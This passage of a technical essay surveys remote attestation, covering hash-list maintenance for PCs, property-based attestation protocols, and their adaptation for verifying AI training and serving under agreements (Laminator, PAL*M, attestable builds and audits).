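O'Gara and colleagues, who support the hardware, list among its benefits that companies could enforce their own terms of service. Some customers have breached Nvidia's terms by connecting large numbers of its cheaper gaming GPUs to train AI, and monitoring could help Nvidia keep the gaming and AI markets separate. This is close to Anderson's warning that trusted computing would help companies charge customers more.

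The same paper describes chips that would slow down or stop when a licence ran out. In one version that Ansari discusses, an unlicensed GPU would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells licences that unlock features in some of its processors. A government could use the mechanism to enforce a treaty, but a vendor could use it to collect fees, and a chip-producing state could use it to pressure another country.

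Ansari supports more research on hardware controls but takes seriously the danger that established AI companies might turn the rules against competitors, or that governments might use them to suppress academic or open-source research. Ansari believes better engineering alone cannot resolve the political objections.

Phones give critics a further argument, because Play Integrity shut some GrapheneOS users out of services without any change to their hardware.

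If owners could refuse or override attestation, a state that suspects an AI company would have to rely on satellite images, power use, inspections and interviews with staff. Harack and colleagues find these useful for locating data centres and estimating their size, but not for establishing what the chips are computing. Anyone who rejects hardware that owners can't override therefore has to accept weaker verification or fewer agreements.

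Gloria Z offers a partial reply. Without attestation, governments might enforce AI rules by reading people's conversations, whereas an attested system can apply the rules and keep the conversations private. Citizens' representatives could also use attestation to check that their own government was not misusing AI for surveillance. Stallman's argument is also weaker for large AI companies, which are in a much stronger position than the home PC owners he was defending. It has more force for universities and small companies, which may end up using the same chips.

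The strongest evidence against this position would be a system that ran for years in which neither the vendor nor a government could add conditions without the owner's consent. In theory, the network taps come closest because they need no secret key in the AI chip. But the verifier could later ask to search old records for something new, so the owner would need a say in which programs the isolated computers run.

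### Four disputed questions

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and the PC era provides evidence on each.

It is unclear whether anyone can keep the reference values current. An auditor who relies on TEEs needs the correct hashes for every release of the AI software and the firmware beneath it. Rerunning the work does not remove the need to track versions, because it requires the exact model and software versions.

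Whether the verifier must identify individual devices depends on what is being checked. A customer may only need to know that a server is genuine, but an inspector looking for missing or altered chips has to tell one chip from another. Another question is who would issue the identities. A register of chips would show whoever kept it where a country's computing power is.

TEEs depend on keys staying secret from a hostile owner. Tamper evidence can tolerate some stolen keys, as long as inspectors can discover the thefts. Cankaya's taps are meant to remain useful even if every key in the AI chips leaks.

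The chip vendor controls the root of trust in today's TEEs. Cankaya would have each side rely on its own equipment, and Stallman would give control to the owner. A state that distrusts both the vendor and the owner cannot accept a root of trust controlled by either.

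## Why hash lists for PC software became unmanageable

Binary attestation identifies software by the exact hash of its files, so a verifier needs the correct hash for every release of every component. Many engineers who wanted to attest ordinary PCs concluded that nobody could compile such a list. TPMs reported hashes reliably enough, but no one could tell a verifier which ones were good. An auditor of AI servers would need the same kind of list.

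### Ten million register values or fifty hashes

Suppose a PC loads ten components in a fixed order, and a verifier accepts five versions of each. A register that records all ten can end at any of 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 acceptable values. If the verifier reads the event log instead, it can look up each component separately and needs only 10 × 5 = 50 hashes.

| What the verifier accepts | Possible register values | Hashes to list |
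| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten components, five versions each, fixed order | 9,765,625 | 50 |
| The same, plus a sixth version of one component | 11,718,750 | 51 |
| Five versions each, with three components in any order among themselves | 58,593,750 | 50 |
| Five versions each, with all ten in any order | About 35 trillion | 50 |

Real fleets have the same problem. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, a practitioner's blog post from April 2026, describes a company with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three versions of the temporary file system Linux uses at startup. That makes 72 combinations for one hardware model and 360 for five. The order of measurements can also change between two boots of the same machine, because drivers and peripherals do not always start in the same sequence. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges in its specification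 that for operating system boot code "there may never be a single 'known good' PCR value".

Sealed storage also needs a predictable register value. Sassu (2018), in *Simple RA Protocol*, pointed out that Linux could not seal the key protecting its file metadata to a particular running system, because nobody knew in advance what the register would hold.

The event log lets a verifier check each component against a list of 50 approved hashes instead of listing all 9,765,625 combinations. This check is weaker because it accepts every combination, including any in which two approved versions are unsafe together. Somebody also has to vouch for each of the 50 versions and every replacement.

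### Taking the measurements was cheap

IBM's 2004 system, now part of Linux as the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), showed that a machine could easily record its software. Sailer and colleagues counted about 250 measurements on a typical web server. A Red Hat desktop accumulated 500 to 600 in a week, including 60 to 100 for shell scripts and similar files.

At about 5.4 milliseconds each, 600 new files would add a little over three seconds over the week, plus the time to hash large files at roughly 80 megabytes a second. Checking a file that had not changed took 0.08 microseconds.

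The IBM group compared its file hashes with those of Terra, a research system that hashes a virtual machine's disk block by block. Terra produced about 20 megabytes of hashes for a 4-gigabyte virtual machine, which is consistent with one 20-byte hash for every 4 kilobytes of disk, or about a million hashes. The web server's 250 file hashes fit into 5 kilobytes. File hashes are also easier to interpret, because one can match a known version of a known program, while a changed block hash shows only that something on that part of the disk is different. The IBM group called fingerprinting all the running software "surprisingly tractable".

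Speed was not the obstacle in later experiments either. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports no noticeable slowdown in compiling a Linux kernel while IMA measured every program that ran and every file that the administrator's account read. It also reports that Keylime detected an unlisted script in less than a second.

*TPM-Attest* (2026) reports a similar success on a consumer desktop with a firmware TPM. The researchers ran 500 attestations, 100 for each of five kinds of cheating: a replaced program, a shortened log, a duplicated log, a replayed quote and a fake TPM in software. The server rejected all 500. But every attestation was an attack, so the experiment did not measure how often the server would reject an honest machine after an update.

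### How quickly the lists change

In *On the Feasibility of Remote Attestation for Web Services*, Lyle and Martin (2009) set out to measure the work of maintaining hash lists, which critics were already saying made attestation impractical. They argued that attestation might not be too fragile for web services. In *Trusted Computing and Provenance*, they report, based on data from 2006 to 2009, that a typical web service needs only about 22 updates a year, which add fewer than 500 new hashes in total. Most of the machines in such a service run nearly the same software, so one list can serve them all.

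A few busy days can produce many more changes than that. *SLEUTH* (2018), which describes a system that reconstructs attacks from audit logs, uses data collected from four Ubuntu servers over three to five days. The period included four security updates and, on one server, an upgrade that changed 110 packages. Several thousand program and script files changed. This count is not directly comparable with Lyle and Martin's because it covers files on disk, whereas IMA records only the files a machine loads. Still, a verifier cannot know in advance which of the new files a machine will load, so to be safe its list has to include them all.

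Two years after their study of web services, Lyle and Martin co-wrote a much more pessimistic paper about customers' PCs, *Achieving Attestation with Less Effort* (Huh, Kim and colleagues, 2011). It considers a bank that wants to attest its customers' PCs. The bank would have to recognise several operating systems and a huge range of antivirus programs and firewalls. It would need to keep old versions on its list, because many people update late, and accept each new patch as soon as customers installed it. The paper concludes that no service provider would pay for this just to improve security.

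The bank could shorten its list by telling customers which software to run. Huh and colleagues point to South Korea, where banks required customers to install particular security plug-ins for Microsoft's browser, which tied customers to Windows. The researchers expected customers elsewhere to switch banks if given such a requirement. Prescribing the software would also show attackers which programs to study for weaknesses.

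The optimistic and pessimistic papers are compatible. Whoever runs a web service chooses its software and can list each update before installing it, as companies do for their own computers. A bank learns about a customer's new program only when an unfamiliar hash appears in a log. The number of hashes therefore matters less than whether the verifier controls the software, or at least knows in advance what will be installed.

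Even organisations that control their machines have trouble when they work together. *Managing application whitelists in trusted distributed systems* examines computing grids shared by several institutions. If each institution keeps its own list of approved programs, the lists conflict, and many useful services look untrustworthy to users at other institutions.

### False alarms

Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* suggests a test in which an administrator runs a harmless script that prints "hello world". In the sample output, the verifier recognises 781 log entries but fails the machine because that one script is not on its list.

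An experimental study of Keylime and IMA, cited in *PRA-TLS* (2026), found that unexpected operating system updates also made healthy machines fail attestation. The study uncovered five weaknesses that let attackers escape detection. In their 2025 talk *Toward usable open source remote attestation for cloud and edge*, Red Hat engineers Sturmann and Peters still listed accessible ways to generate policies and methods for handling updates among the things that would make attestation feasible.

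An operator can reduce false alarms by excluding files that change often. Keylime's demonstration policy ignores logs, temporary files and a file system that containers commonly use. But an intruder can hide a program in any location the policy excludes.

### What a complete list still misses

Scripts are hard to measure because the kernel treats a script as an ordinary file that another program reads. Sailer and colleagues changed the bash shell to have the kernel measure each script before running it. They expected Perl and Java to require more help from application programmers.

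That help was still incomplete two decades later. Wang (2025), a researcher at the University of Illinois, reported to the Linux developers that IMA measured a script when a user ran it directly, but measured only the interpreter when the user passed the script to the interpreter as an argument. Measuring every file that any program reads would include the script, but also a vast amount of ordinary data. Linux 6.14 introduced a way for interpreters to have the kernel check a script before they run it, but this helps only if each interpreter uses it.

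Configuration files are a further problem even when a machine measures them, because a vendor can publish the hash of its web server but not the hash of every customer's settings. According to *PDRIMA* (2025), researchers have extended IMA to text files that it normally leaves out and have tried to make its register predictable, but these extensions all still depend on a sound kernel.

IMA also tries to record each file only once, which kept the log short in IBM's experiments. Wang's tests revealed a way to exploit this:

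1. A machine runs a program with a security hole, and the log records its hash.
2. The administrator installs a corrected version, and the log records the second hash.
3. An intruder puts the old version back in the same place and runs it.
4. The kernel has already recorded that file, so it adds nothing to the log.

Updating the list does not fully solve this. If a verifier reads the whole log and has removed the old hash from its list, it will reject every machine that has legitimately run the old version since its last reboot. If it keeps the hash, it cannot distinguish a patched machine from one that an intruder has returned to the old version. In February 2025 the Linux developers were open to measuring files again after a set time, but nobody had submitted the code.

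A list also cannot exclude a program whose flaws nobody has discovered. If an attacker takes over an approved program while it is running, the file on disk keeps its approved hash. Lee-Thorp (2010) concluded in *Attestation in Trusted Computing* that applying the standard measurements to a running system did not capture its state adequately and did not scale.

### Why vendors did not publish the good values

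Lee-Thorp writes that the trusted computing specifications included a "Validation Entity" that would vouch that certain measurements belonged to trustworthy, properly working components. Yet as of April 2026, according to Unmitigated Risk, no public database of good TPM measurements had ever existed. Companies that attest large fleets build their own lists by measuring machines they believe to be clean, so thousands of them repeat the same work.

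Standard file formats for reference values already exist. The Trusted Computing Group has defined one, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has developed another. Under RFC 9683, a task force document, software suppliers must provide signed reference values, but this applies only to network equipment. PC and server makers have no such obligation, and most do not publish them.

Vendors probably had little incentive to publish the hashes of their software. Publishing adds work to every release, and most of the benefit goes to whoever verifies the machine. One vendor's hashes are also of limited use without the others', because a PC starts with software from several makers. As long as few outsiders used attestation to check PCs, vendors saw little demand for published hashes, and the lack of them discouraged outsiders from starting.

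Unmitigated Risk describes this as a solvable coordination problem and compares it with website certificates. Certificate authorities could issue false certificates unnoticed until public logs exposed them. A similar log for reference values would let anyone check what a vendor had published, and Google already has one for the system images of its Pixel phones. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because browser makers could reject certificates from an authority that refused to cooperate, and it is less clear who could put similar pressure on firmware makers. Microsoft might, since it sets the hardware requirements for Windows.

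### Firmware logs in 2026

Firmware is the hardest part of a PC's event log to judge because its entries often contain only a hash, a memory address and a size. A verifier cannot tell whose code the hash represents, or which version, unless the maker has published the hash.

Unmitigated Risk gives examples from Intel and Dell. Intel requires a confidentiality agreement before it discloses how its Boot Guard feature produces measurements. A management subsystem in Intel's chips adds other measurements, which verifiers need the company's private documentation to evaluate. Dell records configuration data in an undocumented format. A company with machines from several makers therefore has to learn each maker's practices separately.

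The log's labels are not reliable either, because the hash does not cover an entry's type or description. Someone who controls the machine could change an entry's description, and the replayed log would still match the quote. A careful verifier can use the description as a hint about where to look, but needs a known hash, or data it can hash itself, before it accepts the entry.

### Shorter lists and what they give up

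File signatures can replace most of the hashes. The company that distributes the software signs each file, and the kernel adds the signature to the file's log entry. The verifier then needs the company's public key instead of thousands of hashes, and it can accept a signed update without having the new hashes in advance. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.3 includes file signatures in its packages.

According to Keylime, signatures do not prevent an intruder from renaming a file or, as with secure boot, replacing it with an older signed version. The verifier could keep a list of bad versions, which would be shorter than a list of all good ones but would also need constant updating. Programs from other sources still need hashes or exclusions, and even an administrator's two-line script will fail until somebody adds it to the policy.

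*SLEUTH* had made a similar trade-off on Ubuntu. It used one rule to mark files installed by the normal package manager as trusted, and an update of several thousand files caused no false alarms. This rule protects against a program from an unknown source but not against a bad package from the approved one.

A verifier can instead check the entries in the boot log against a policy, much as companies check the startup settings of their Windows PCs. The policy might require a kernel signed by a trusted key and a firmware version from an approved list. The attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft all check properties of the log this way. The verifier needs software that can interpret each manufacturer's log, and the checks reveal little about programs that start later.

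A security team can also seal the machine's secrets to the team's signing key and sign a new set of register values after each update, much as England and colleagues proposed for Palladium. This suits a company that controls its own updates, but it has the same drawback of relying on whoever holds the key.

The most radical remedy is to reduce the amount of software that the verifier has to recognise. Lee-Thorp suggested restructuring applications so that less of their code needed to be trusted, and Huh and colleagues designed a small checking program for this purpose:

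1. The customer's PC starts the checker with a dynamic launch, after the operating system is already running.
2. The checker compares the PC's other measurements with a list that the customer has chosen.
3. It reports whether they match, along with facts about the list, such as who signed it and whether anyone has updated it recently.
4. The bank verifies the hash of the checker and the processor's startup code and then decides whether the list is good enough.

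The bank only has to keep a few hashes current, and the customer can choose the other software and keep the details private, but the bank no longer learns exactly what is running. Somebody, perhaps an antivirus company or an internet provider, must still compile the customer's list, so much of the work remains even though the bank no longer does it. A checker that reports facts about a machine also begins to resemble property-based attestation, which doesn't tie the verifier to exact binaries.

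| What the verifier checks | What it has to keep current | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact register values | Every acceptable combination | Tolerance of any update |
| Every hash in the log | Every acceptable version of every file | Tolerance of unlisted updates |
| File signatures | Keys, and hashes for unsigned files | Detection of old signed versions |
| Properties of the boot log | Rules and software for each maker's log format | Knowledge of programs that start later |
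| A small checking program | The hashes of the checker and its startup code | Knowledge of the other software |

Exact matching is practical when a single fixed image always produces the same measurement. Unmitigated Risk gives Intel's SGX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as examples. A PC has no such fixed image, because its owner can install anything.

### A test for general-purpose PCs

A bank could rely on such a system only if its error rate were very low. Suppose a bank has ten million customers, and each customer's PC receives 22 updates a year, the rate that Lyle and Martin reported for web services. If one update in a thousand reached a customer before its hashes reached the bank, the bank would wrongly refuse about 220,000 connections a year, or 600 a day, even if each such update caused only one refusal.

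A convincing trial would run for at least a year on PCs from several makers, with automatic updates on and owners free to install what they liked. The verifier would use only published reference values and signing keys, without measuring a clean copy of each machine or signing confidentiality agreements. It would have to account for every firmware entry and keep false refusals far below 600 a day for ten million customers. It would also have to detect an old signed program with a known vulnerability, a dangerous change to a settings file and a malicious script run by an approved interpreter. As of April 2026, most manufacturers had not published the firmware values the trial would need.

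## Attesting properties instead of exact binaries

A bank that insists on browser A probably just wants a browser that no virus has altered and that protects the customer's password. Browser B might meet those requirements equally well, but a list of hashes cannot express them. In 2004 three groups of researchers proposed attesting a program's behaviour instead. In property-based attestation, the verifier names a property and the machine proves that its software has that property, whichever program it runs. An update that keeps the property doesn't need a new entry on the verifier's list.

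### Three proposals from 2004

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble made the general case for attesting properties instead of exact binaries. They informally define a property as an aspect of a platform's behaviour with respect to a requirement, such as keeping programs strictly separate or following privacy law. A certifier studies a configuration and signs a certificate stating that the configuration has the property. An owner could also seal secrets to a property, so that the secrets would stay accessible after a harmless update. Sadeghi and Stüble hoped that property-based attestation would stop film companies and large software vendors from using attestation to shut out Linux.

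*Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues, 2004), from IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, describes a design in which a machine sends its measurements to a verification proxy. The proxy looks up each component in signed directories and tells the verifier only which properties the machine has, such as being free of certain vulnerabilities. The proxy can be a separate server or a protected program on the machine itself. The IBM group thought exact hashes were practical for a company whose machines share a few standard configurations, and meant its proposal for everyone else.

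In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) proposed using a program to establish the property. A trusted virtual machine, similar to the one that runs Java programs, would run applications, check their behaviour and report on it. It could also attest to things that change while a program runs. The researchers built a prototype and tried it on a peer-to-peer network protocol and a distributed computation. The verifier still needs a hash, but only for the virtual machine instead of for thousands of programs.

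A virtual machine can only report properties that a computer can check. Proof-carrying code has the same limit. The developer supplies a mathematical proof with the program, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. This requires no certifier, but Imamura points out that the recipient must have the code and that the proofs cover only what their logic can express, such as memory safety. Sadeghi and Stüble considered proof-carrying code a long-term hope. They wrote in 2004 that not even film companies could state their requirements formally enough to use it, which left certifiers as the remaining option.

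### The 2006 protocol: a hidden certificate

Showing a verifier the certifier's certificate would reveal the configuration it covers. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) describes a way to prove that a machine has a suitable certificate without showing it. The protocol represents the machine's whole configuration as a single number, *c*.

1. The certifier examines a configuration, signs the pair of configuration and property, and publishes the certificate. It takes no further part.
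2. The verifier sends the machine a nonce.
3. The TPM chooses a secret random number *r* and computes a commitment, C = g^c × h^r mod P, where g, h and P are public numbers. It signs C together with the nonce.
4. The TPM gives C, *r* and the signature to the machine's own software, which disguises the certificate with another random number.
5. The software produces a zero-knowledge proof of two facts: it has a valid certificate for the property the verifier asked about, and the configuration in that certificate is the one in C.
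6. The verifier checks the TPM's signature, the nonce and the proof.

A toy example shows why C does not reveal the configuration. Let P be 23, g be 2 and h be 3. If the configuration is 5 and the random number is 4, then C is the remainder when 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2592 is divided by 23, which is 16. But 2⁸ × 3⁵ and 2³ × 3⁷ also leave 16, so a verifier who sees 16 cannot tell whether the configuration is 3, 5 or 8. With the real numbers, which are hundreds of digits long, the owner cannot feasibly find another configuration and random number that give the same C, and so cannot switch to another configuration after the TPM has signed.

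The verifier learns that a genuine TPM measured some configuration that this certifier has certified as having the property. The configuration stays secret only if the machine's own software, which knows it, doesn't disclose it.

Revocation is harder than usual, because the verifier cannot look up a hidden configuration on a list of bad ones. The machine has to prove that its configuration differs from every entry. For a revoked configuration c′, it chooses a new random number β and uses *r* to compute a value that works out as

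D = g^(β(c′ − c)) mod P

If the two configurations are the same, the exponent is zero and D is 1. Otherwise D is another number, which β disguises. In the toy example with β = 2, the machine with configuration 5 gets 18 for a revoked configuration 8, and would get 1 if 5 were on the list. Another zero-knowledge proof shows that the machine computed D correctly.

The certifier would usually publish the list of revoked configurations, but the machine and verifier can also agree on a list of their own. A bank could abuse this by declaring every Linux configuration revoked.

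### The 2008 protocol: a shared list

Two companies that want to exchange confidential data may not know of a certifier they both trust, or may not want one. Chen, Löhr and colleagues (2008), in *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party*, let them manage without:

1. The two parties agree on a list of configurations that they both accept as having the property.
2. The verifier sends a nonce. The TPM commits to the machine's real configuration and signs the commitment, as in the 2006 protocol.
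3. Both parties divide C by g^c for each configuration *c* on the list.
4. For the machine's real configuration, the division removes g and leaves h^r. The machine knows *r* and can use it as a signing key. It has no such key for the other entries.
5. The machine makes a ring signature, which proves that the signer holds the key to one of the entries without revealing which.
6. The verifier checks the TPM's signature and the ring signature.

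Suppose the list in the toy example contains configurations 3, 5 and 8. Dividing 16 by 2³, 2⁵ and 2⁸ modulo 23 gives 2, 12 and 13. The machine holds the key for 12, which is the exponent 4 (3⁴ = 12), so it can sign for the second entry. Anyone could find the other two keys by trial and error with numbers this small, but nobody can with realistically large ones.

The parties revoke a configuration by leaving it off the next list. Privacy also depends on the list. If it has only one entry, the verifier learns the exact configuration, and if it has only Windows configurations, the verifier learns that the machine runs Windows. Sadeghi and Stüble had already noticed that a verifier could exclude a system by accepting only properties whose lists omitted it. They suggested that the certifier keep the lists secret, but in the 2008 protocol both parties must know the list.

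| | 2006 protocol | 2008 protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who inspects the configurations | The certifier | The two parties, or someone they ask |
| What the verifier does not learn | Which certified configuration the machine has | Which listed configuration the machine has |
| How revocation works | The machine proves that it differs from each revoked configuration | The parties drop the configuration from the list |
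| What makes the proof longer | Each revoked configuration | Each acceptable configuration |

Both protocols treat a PC's configuration as a single value, so they need a separate certificate or list entry for every possible combination of component versions. Ten components with five versions each would require 9,765,625 of them. The ring signature contains a 20-byte number for every entry, so it would be about 195 megabytes. An event log would shorten the list, but showing the log reveals the configuration. The researchers proposed attesting only a small security kernel with few versions and having that kernel attest to the applications. Ordinary PCs did not have such a kernel, and Microsoft had largely given up on its own version, Palladium, by 2005.

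### Why property-based attestation did not spread

Neither protocol came into general use. The researchers documented several obstacles, but they wrote before the outcome was known, so it is an inference that these obstacles kept companies away.

The best-documented obstacle is that somebody still has to judge every configuration, even if the verifier no longer does. Chen and colleagues conceded in 2008 that the parties to their protocol might not be able to do this themselves and might have to rely on others. Imamura adds that only someone with access to the code can do it for closed software.

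Properties were also hard to define and evaluate, according to the founding papers. Sadeghi and Stüble called it "difficult, if not impossible" in practice to determine or compare the properties of a configuration, and left the method of evaluation out of their paper. Four years later, the 2008 paper still described the formal definition of properties as a subject of research. Two certifiers would probably have meant different things by "protects privacy", which would have made their certificates hard to rely on.

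The evidence about certifiers' incentives is thinner. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2006 that certifiers, following common practice, would be liable only for intentional misconduct and not for weaknesses they failed to notice. A bank that lost money because of a careless certificate would have had no claim against the certifier, so it would have had little reason to pay for a certificate. A certifier that accepted liability would have been insuring other companies' software against unknown flaws. Both points are inferences from one sentence in a technical paper, and they aren't evidence of what potential certifiers thought.

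Hiding the configuration also makes it harder to check for missing patches. In *WS-Attestation*, Yoshihama, Ebringer and colleagues (2005) at IBM's Tokyo laboratory hashed the programs in Red Hat's software packages and matched the packages with published descriptions of vulnerabilities. They could then tell from a machine's hashes alone whether it had a known security hole. A verifier who sees only a property cannot make this check and has to wait for someone to revoke the configuration.

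But an attacker can use the same hashes to choose the most effective attack. The Tokyo group therefore suggested that a trusted service examine the hashes and issue a credential, possibly with an expiry date, stating that the machine had no known vulnerability. Old versions remained a concern, and *A Practical Property-Based Bootstrap Architecture* (Korthaus, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2009) proposed a defence against version rollback that would work even against a dishonest owner. No one has documented how much such problems discouraged potential users.

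The TPM was a smaller obstacle. According to the 2008 paper, the TPM had no command for committing to its own register values and signing the result, though new firmware could have added one. The 2006 protocol includes the same step, so it would presumably have needed the command too. In *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures*, Sfyrakis and Gross (2020) consider the TPM's privacy-preserving attestation complex and hard to deploy in large networks, but they mainly mean schemes that hide a TPM's identity.

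Simpler forms of the idea succeeded. Like IBM's proxy, Google's Play Integrity and Microsoft's health attestation for Windows rely on a trusted company to see the details and pass on a short verdict. That company also makes or certifies the operating system, so it can judge the software with little extra work. This suggests that verifiers did want properties, and that the fuller forms had no independent party willing to do the judging. A lack of demand for hiding the configuration may also have mattered.

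### Laminator and PAL\*M: properties of data and models

Researchers have revived property-based attestation for AI, using TEEs. A TEE can run a computation and then sign a statement of its inputs and outputs. Some useful properties of AI systems can be stated this way, for example that a developer trained a certain model on a certain dataset.

Laminator, from 2025, produces such statements inside Intel's SGX. It can attest how an attribute is distributed in a dataset (such as the ages of the people in it), which data and settings produced a model, how the model scored on a test, and which model gave a particular answer. Asokan reports in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* that attestation added 0.36% to 2.05% to the time for computing a distribution, and at most 0.35% for training and testing. But the models were small classifiers, and Laminator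 cannot use a GPU.

Its successor, PAL\*M, handles large language models. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, combine a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU that can attest to its own state. To attest a training run, the system works like this:

1. Someone requests the run, specifying the model design, the data and the settings, and includes a challenge.
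2. The confidential virtual machine reads and hashes these inputs.
3. It trains the model on the GPU and obtains the GPU's attestation.
4. It hashes the finished model.
5. The processor's attestation hardware signs the hashes and the challenge, together with the measurement of the virtual machine.

Whoever made the request can pass the signed statement to any number of verifiers, who do not have to take part in the run.

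The dataset creates a difficulty, because it is often too large for protected memory and stays on an ordinary disk. The owner could change a record after the virtual machine had hashed the dataset but before training used it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. Training reads records in random order, and a hash that depended on the order, as a PCR does, would come out differently every time. PAL\*M multiplies the hashes instead:

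dataset hash = H(record 1 ‖ 1) × H(record 2 ‖ 2) × … mod q

Here q is a 2,048-bit prime number. The result is the same whatever the order of multiplication, but it changes if any record is changed. Including each record's position in its hash also exposes an owner who secretly swaps records. Outsiders will usually know a dataset by its ordinary hash, so PAL\*M can also attest that the ordinary hash and this one came from the same data.

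The table shows some of the measured times. In the first four rows, the data stayed on disk. The times without PAL\*M already include the overhead of running in a confidential virtual machine.

| Task | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing an attribute's distribution in a collection of books | 331.7 minutes | 577.0 minutes | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 minutes | 425.0 minutes | 6% |
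| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| A chat session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 seconds | 256.2 seconds | 13% |
| Single-prompt test with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues give lower percentages because they divide the extra time by the total that includes it. They report 66% for the single-prompt test, although the time almost tripled. Most of the extra time in that test went on hashing the model's 15 gigabytes, and a chat session spreads that time over many prompts. Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the task, which is a small share of the time for training but a large share for simple counting. When the whole dataset fitted into protected memory, computing the distribution took only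 0.02% longer.

These overheads look acceptable, but the experiments were far smaller than the training runs a treaty would cover. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and the prototype had one GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work and do not consider physical attacks on the hardware.

The attested property is also narrow. To interpret a dataset's hash, the verifier still needs a reference value from someone who has examined the data. The attested distributions and test scores partly avoid this problem because the TEE computes them from the data itself.

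### Attestable builds and audits: a program as the certifier

Imamura's October 2026 proposal replaces the human certifier with a program that anyone can inspect. It has two parts. The first is the attestable build, which Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025. A program called the builder compiles the source code inside a TEE or a similar isolated environment, then signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the finished program. The second part, the attestable audit, is Imamura's own. Another program, the auditor, tests the same source code inside a TEE and signs the result.

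Suppose that an AI company runs closed software on its servers, and a customer wants evidence that it does not leak prompts. The hashes here are shortened and invented:

1. The company gives its source code to the builder. The build certificate states that source 7c1, with build settings e40, produces program 9af.
2. The company gives the same source and settings to the auditor, which searches for ways that a prompt could leave the program. The audit certificate states that source 7c1, with build settings e40, passed this audit under these rules.
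3. The company starts the program, and its server attests to the customer that it is running 9af.
4. The customer computes the hashes of the builder and the auditor from their published code and checks that they match the ones in the certificates.
5. The customer checks that 9af appears in both the server's attestation and the build certificate, and that 7c1 and e40 appear in both certificates.

The customer can conclude that the running program came from source code that passed the audit, without seeing the source code or the program. The matching hashes also expose the obvious ways to cheat:

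| What the company tries | What the customer finds |
| --- | --- |
| It audits harmless source code but runs a different program, d18 | The server attests to d18, but the build certificate names 9af |
| It also presents a genuine build certificate for d18 | That certificate names source b52, but the audit certificate names 7c1 |
| It alters the auditor so that everything passes | The auditor's hash no longer matches the published version |

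The customer needs reference values for the builder and auditor, but not for each release of the company's software, because every release comes with its own certificates. An audit certificate shows that a known program ran the test, which is more than the certificates of 2006 could show, since a certifier's signature proves only that the certifier signed. Nobody has to stake their reputation on a judgement about someone else's code, which may ease the incentive problem.

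The method also works for a language model's weights. No builder is needed, because the auditor can benchmark the weights file directly, for instance to measure how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in its input. The server then attests to the hash of the weights it has loaded.

Imamura has built only part of this system. The prototype runs Bandit, a security scanner, on a Python script inside SGX and produces a valid certificate of the result. Imamura gives no timings but expects the overhead to be the TEE's usual slowdown plus the attestation, and considers zero-knowledge proofs impractical for tasks as heavy as compiling a large program.

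The certificates are only as reliable as the tools inside the builder and auditor. A malicious compiler could insert a back door into a program whose source code is harmless, and the build certificate would still be valid. Publishing the builder and auditor gives outsiders a chance to find such a compiler, but only if they inspect the tools. An audit of the source code also misses libraries that the program loads from the server at run time, so the server has to attest to them separately. Because an attacker with physical access may be able to extract a TEE's signing key, Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the builder and auditor, though rival states might struggle to agree on a host.

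A company can also run many audits and show only the favourable results. If an unsafe model passes a randomised test one time in 20, a company that runs the test 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one pass, and the certificate for that pass is genuine. Imamura recommends that verifiers specify in advance which audit they require. For a randomised test, they would also have to fix the random choices or find out how many attempts the company made.

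Even an honestly chosen audit certifies only what it tests. A formal proof can establish that a program meets a written specification, under stated assumptions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, shows only that none of those inputs made it fail. Imamura lets the verifier decide how much to rely on a verdict. A state that wants evidence of a model's safety therefore still has to find a test for safety, much as film companies in 2004 would have had to specify what they wanted from a PC.

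## Whether AI software stacks repeat the hash-list problem

Property-based attestation shortens a verifier's list of reference values, but the verifier still has to recognise the software that attests to the property. Nobody could maintain such a list for customers' PCs. AI servers might have the same problem because they run many layers of software, the layers change often, and several suppliers keep their code secret. But it should help that one company sets up thousands of nearly identical servers and decides what runs on them. For servers that answer requests with a finished model, the list seems short enough to maintain, though it is harder to find someone who can judge the software on it. For research on new models, the list may again be impossible to maintain.

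### Eight layers and 24 hashes

A cloud server that runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine has eight layers, not counting the host's own software: processor firmware, the virtual firmware that starts the virtual machine, an operating system with the GPU driver, GPU firmware, mathematical libraries, a container (a package holding an application and the files it needs), the serving code and the model's weights. If a verifier accepts three versions of each layer, the layers can combine in 3⁸ = 6,561 ways. A verifier who checks each layer separately needs only 8 × 3 = 24 hashes.

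The operator can pin versions, which means fixing the exact version of every component in a release. With three releases in use, only three of the 6,561 combinations should occur, and the verifier can refuse the rest. A bank could not do this with its customers' PCs, because it had to accept whatever mixture of approved versions each owner had installed.

Frequent updates would not make the list unmanageable either. An operator that replaced all eight layers every week would produce 8 × 52 = 416 new hashes a year, still below the 500 that Lyle and Martin gave as the limit for a typical web service. Drivers add few entries. In an advisory on its H100 generation of chips, Nvidia names six builds of one driver branch, so accepting the whole branch would require six entries.

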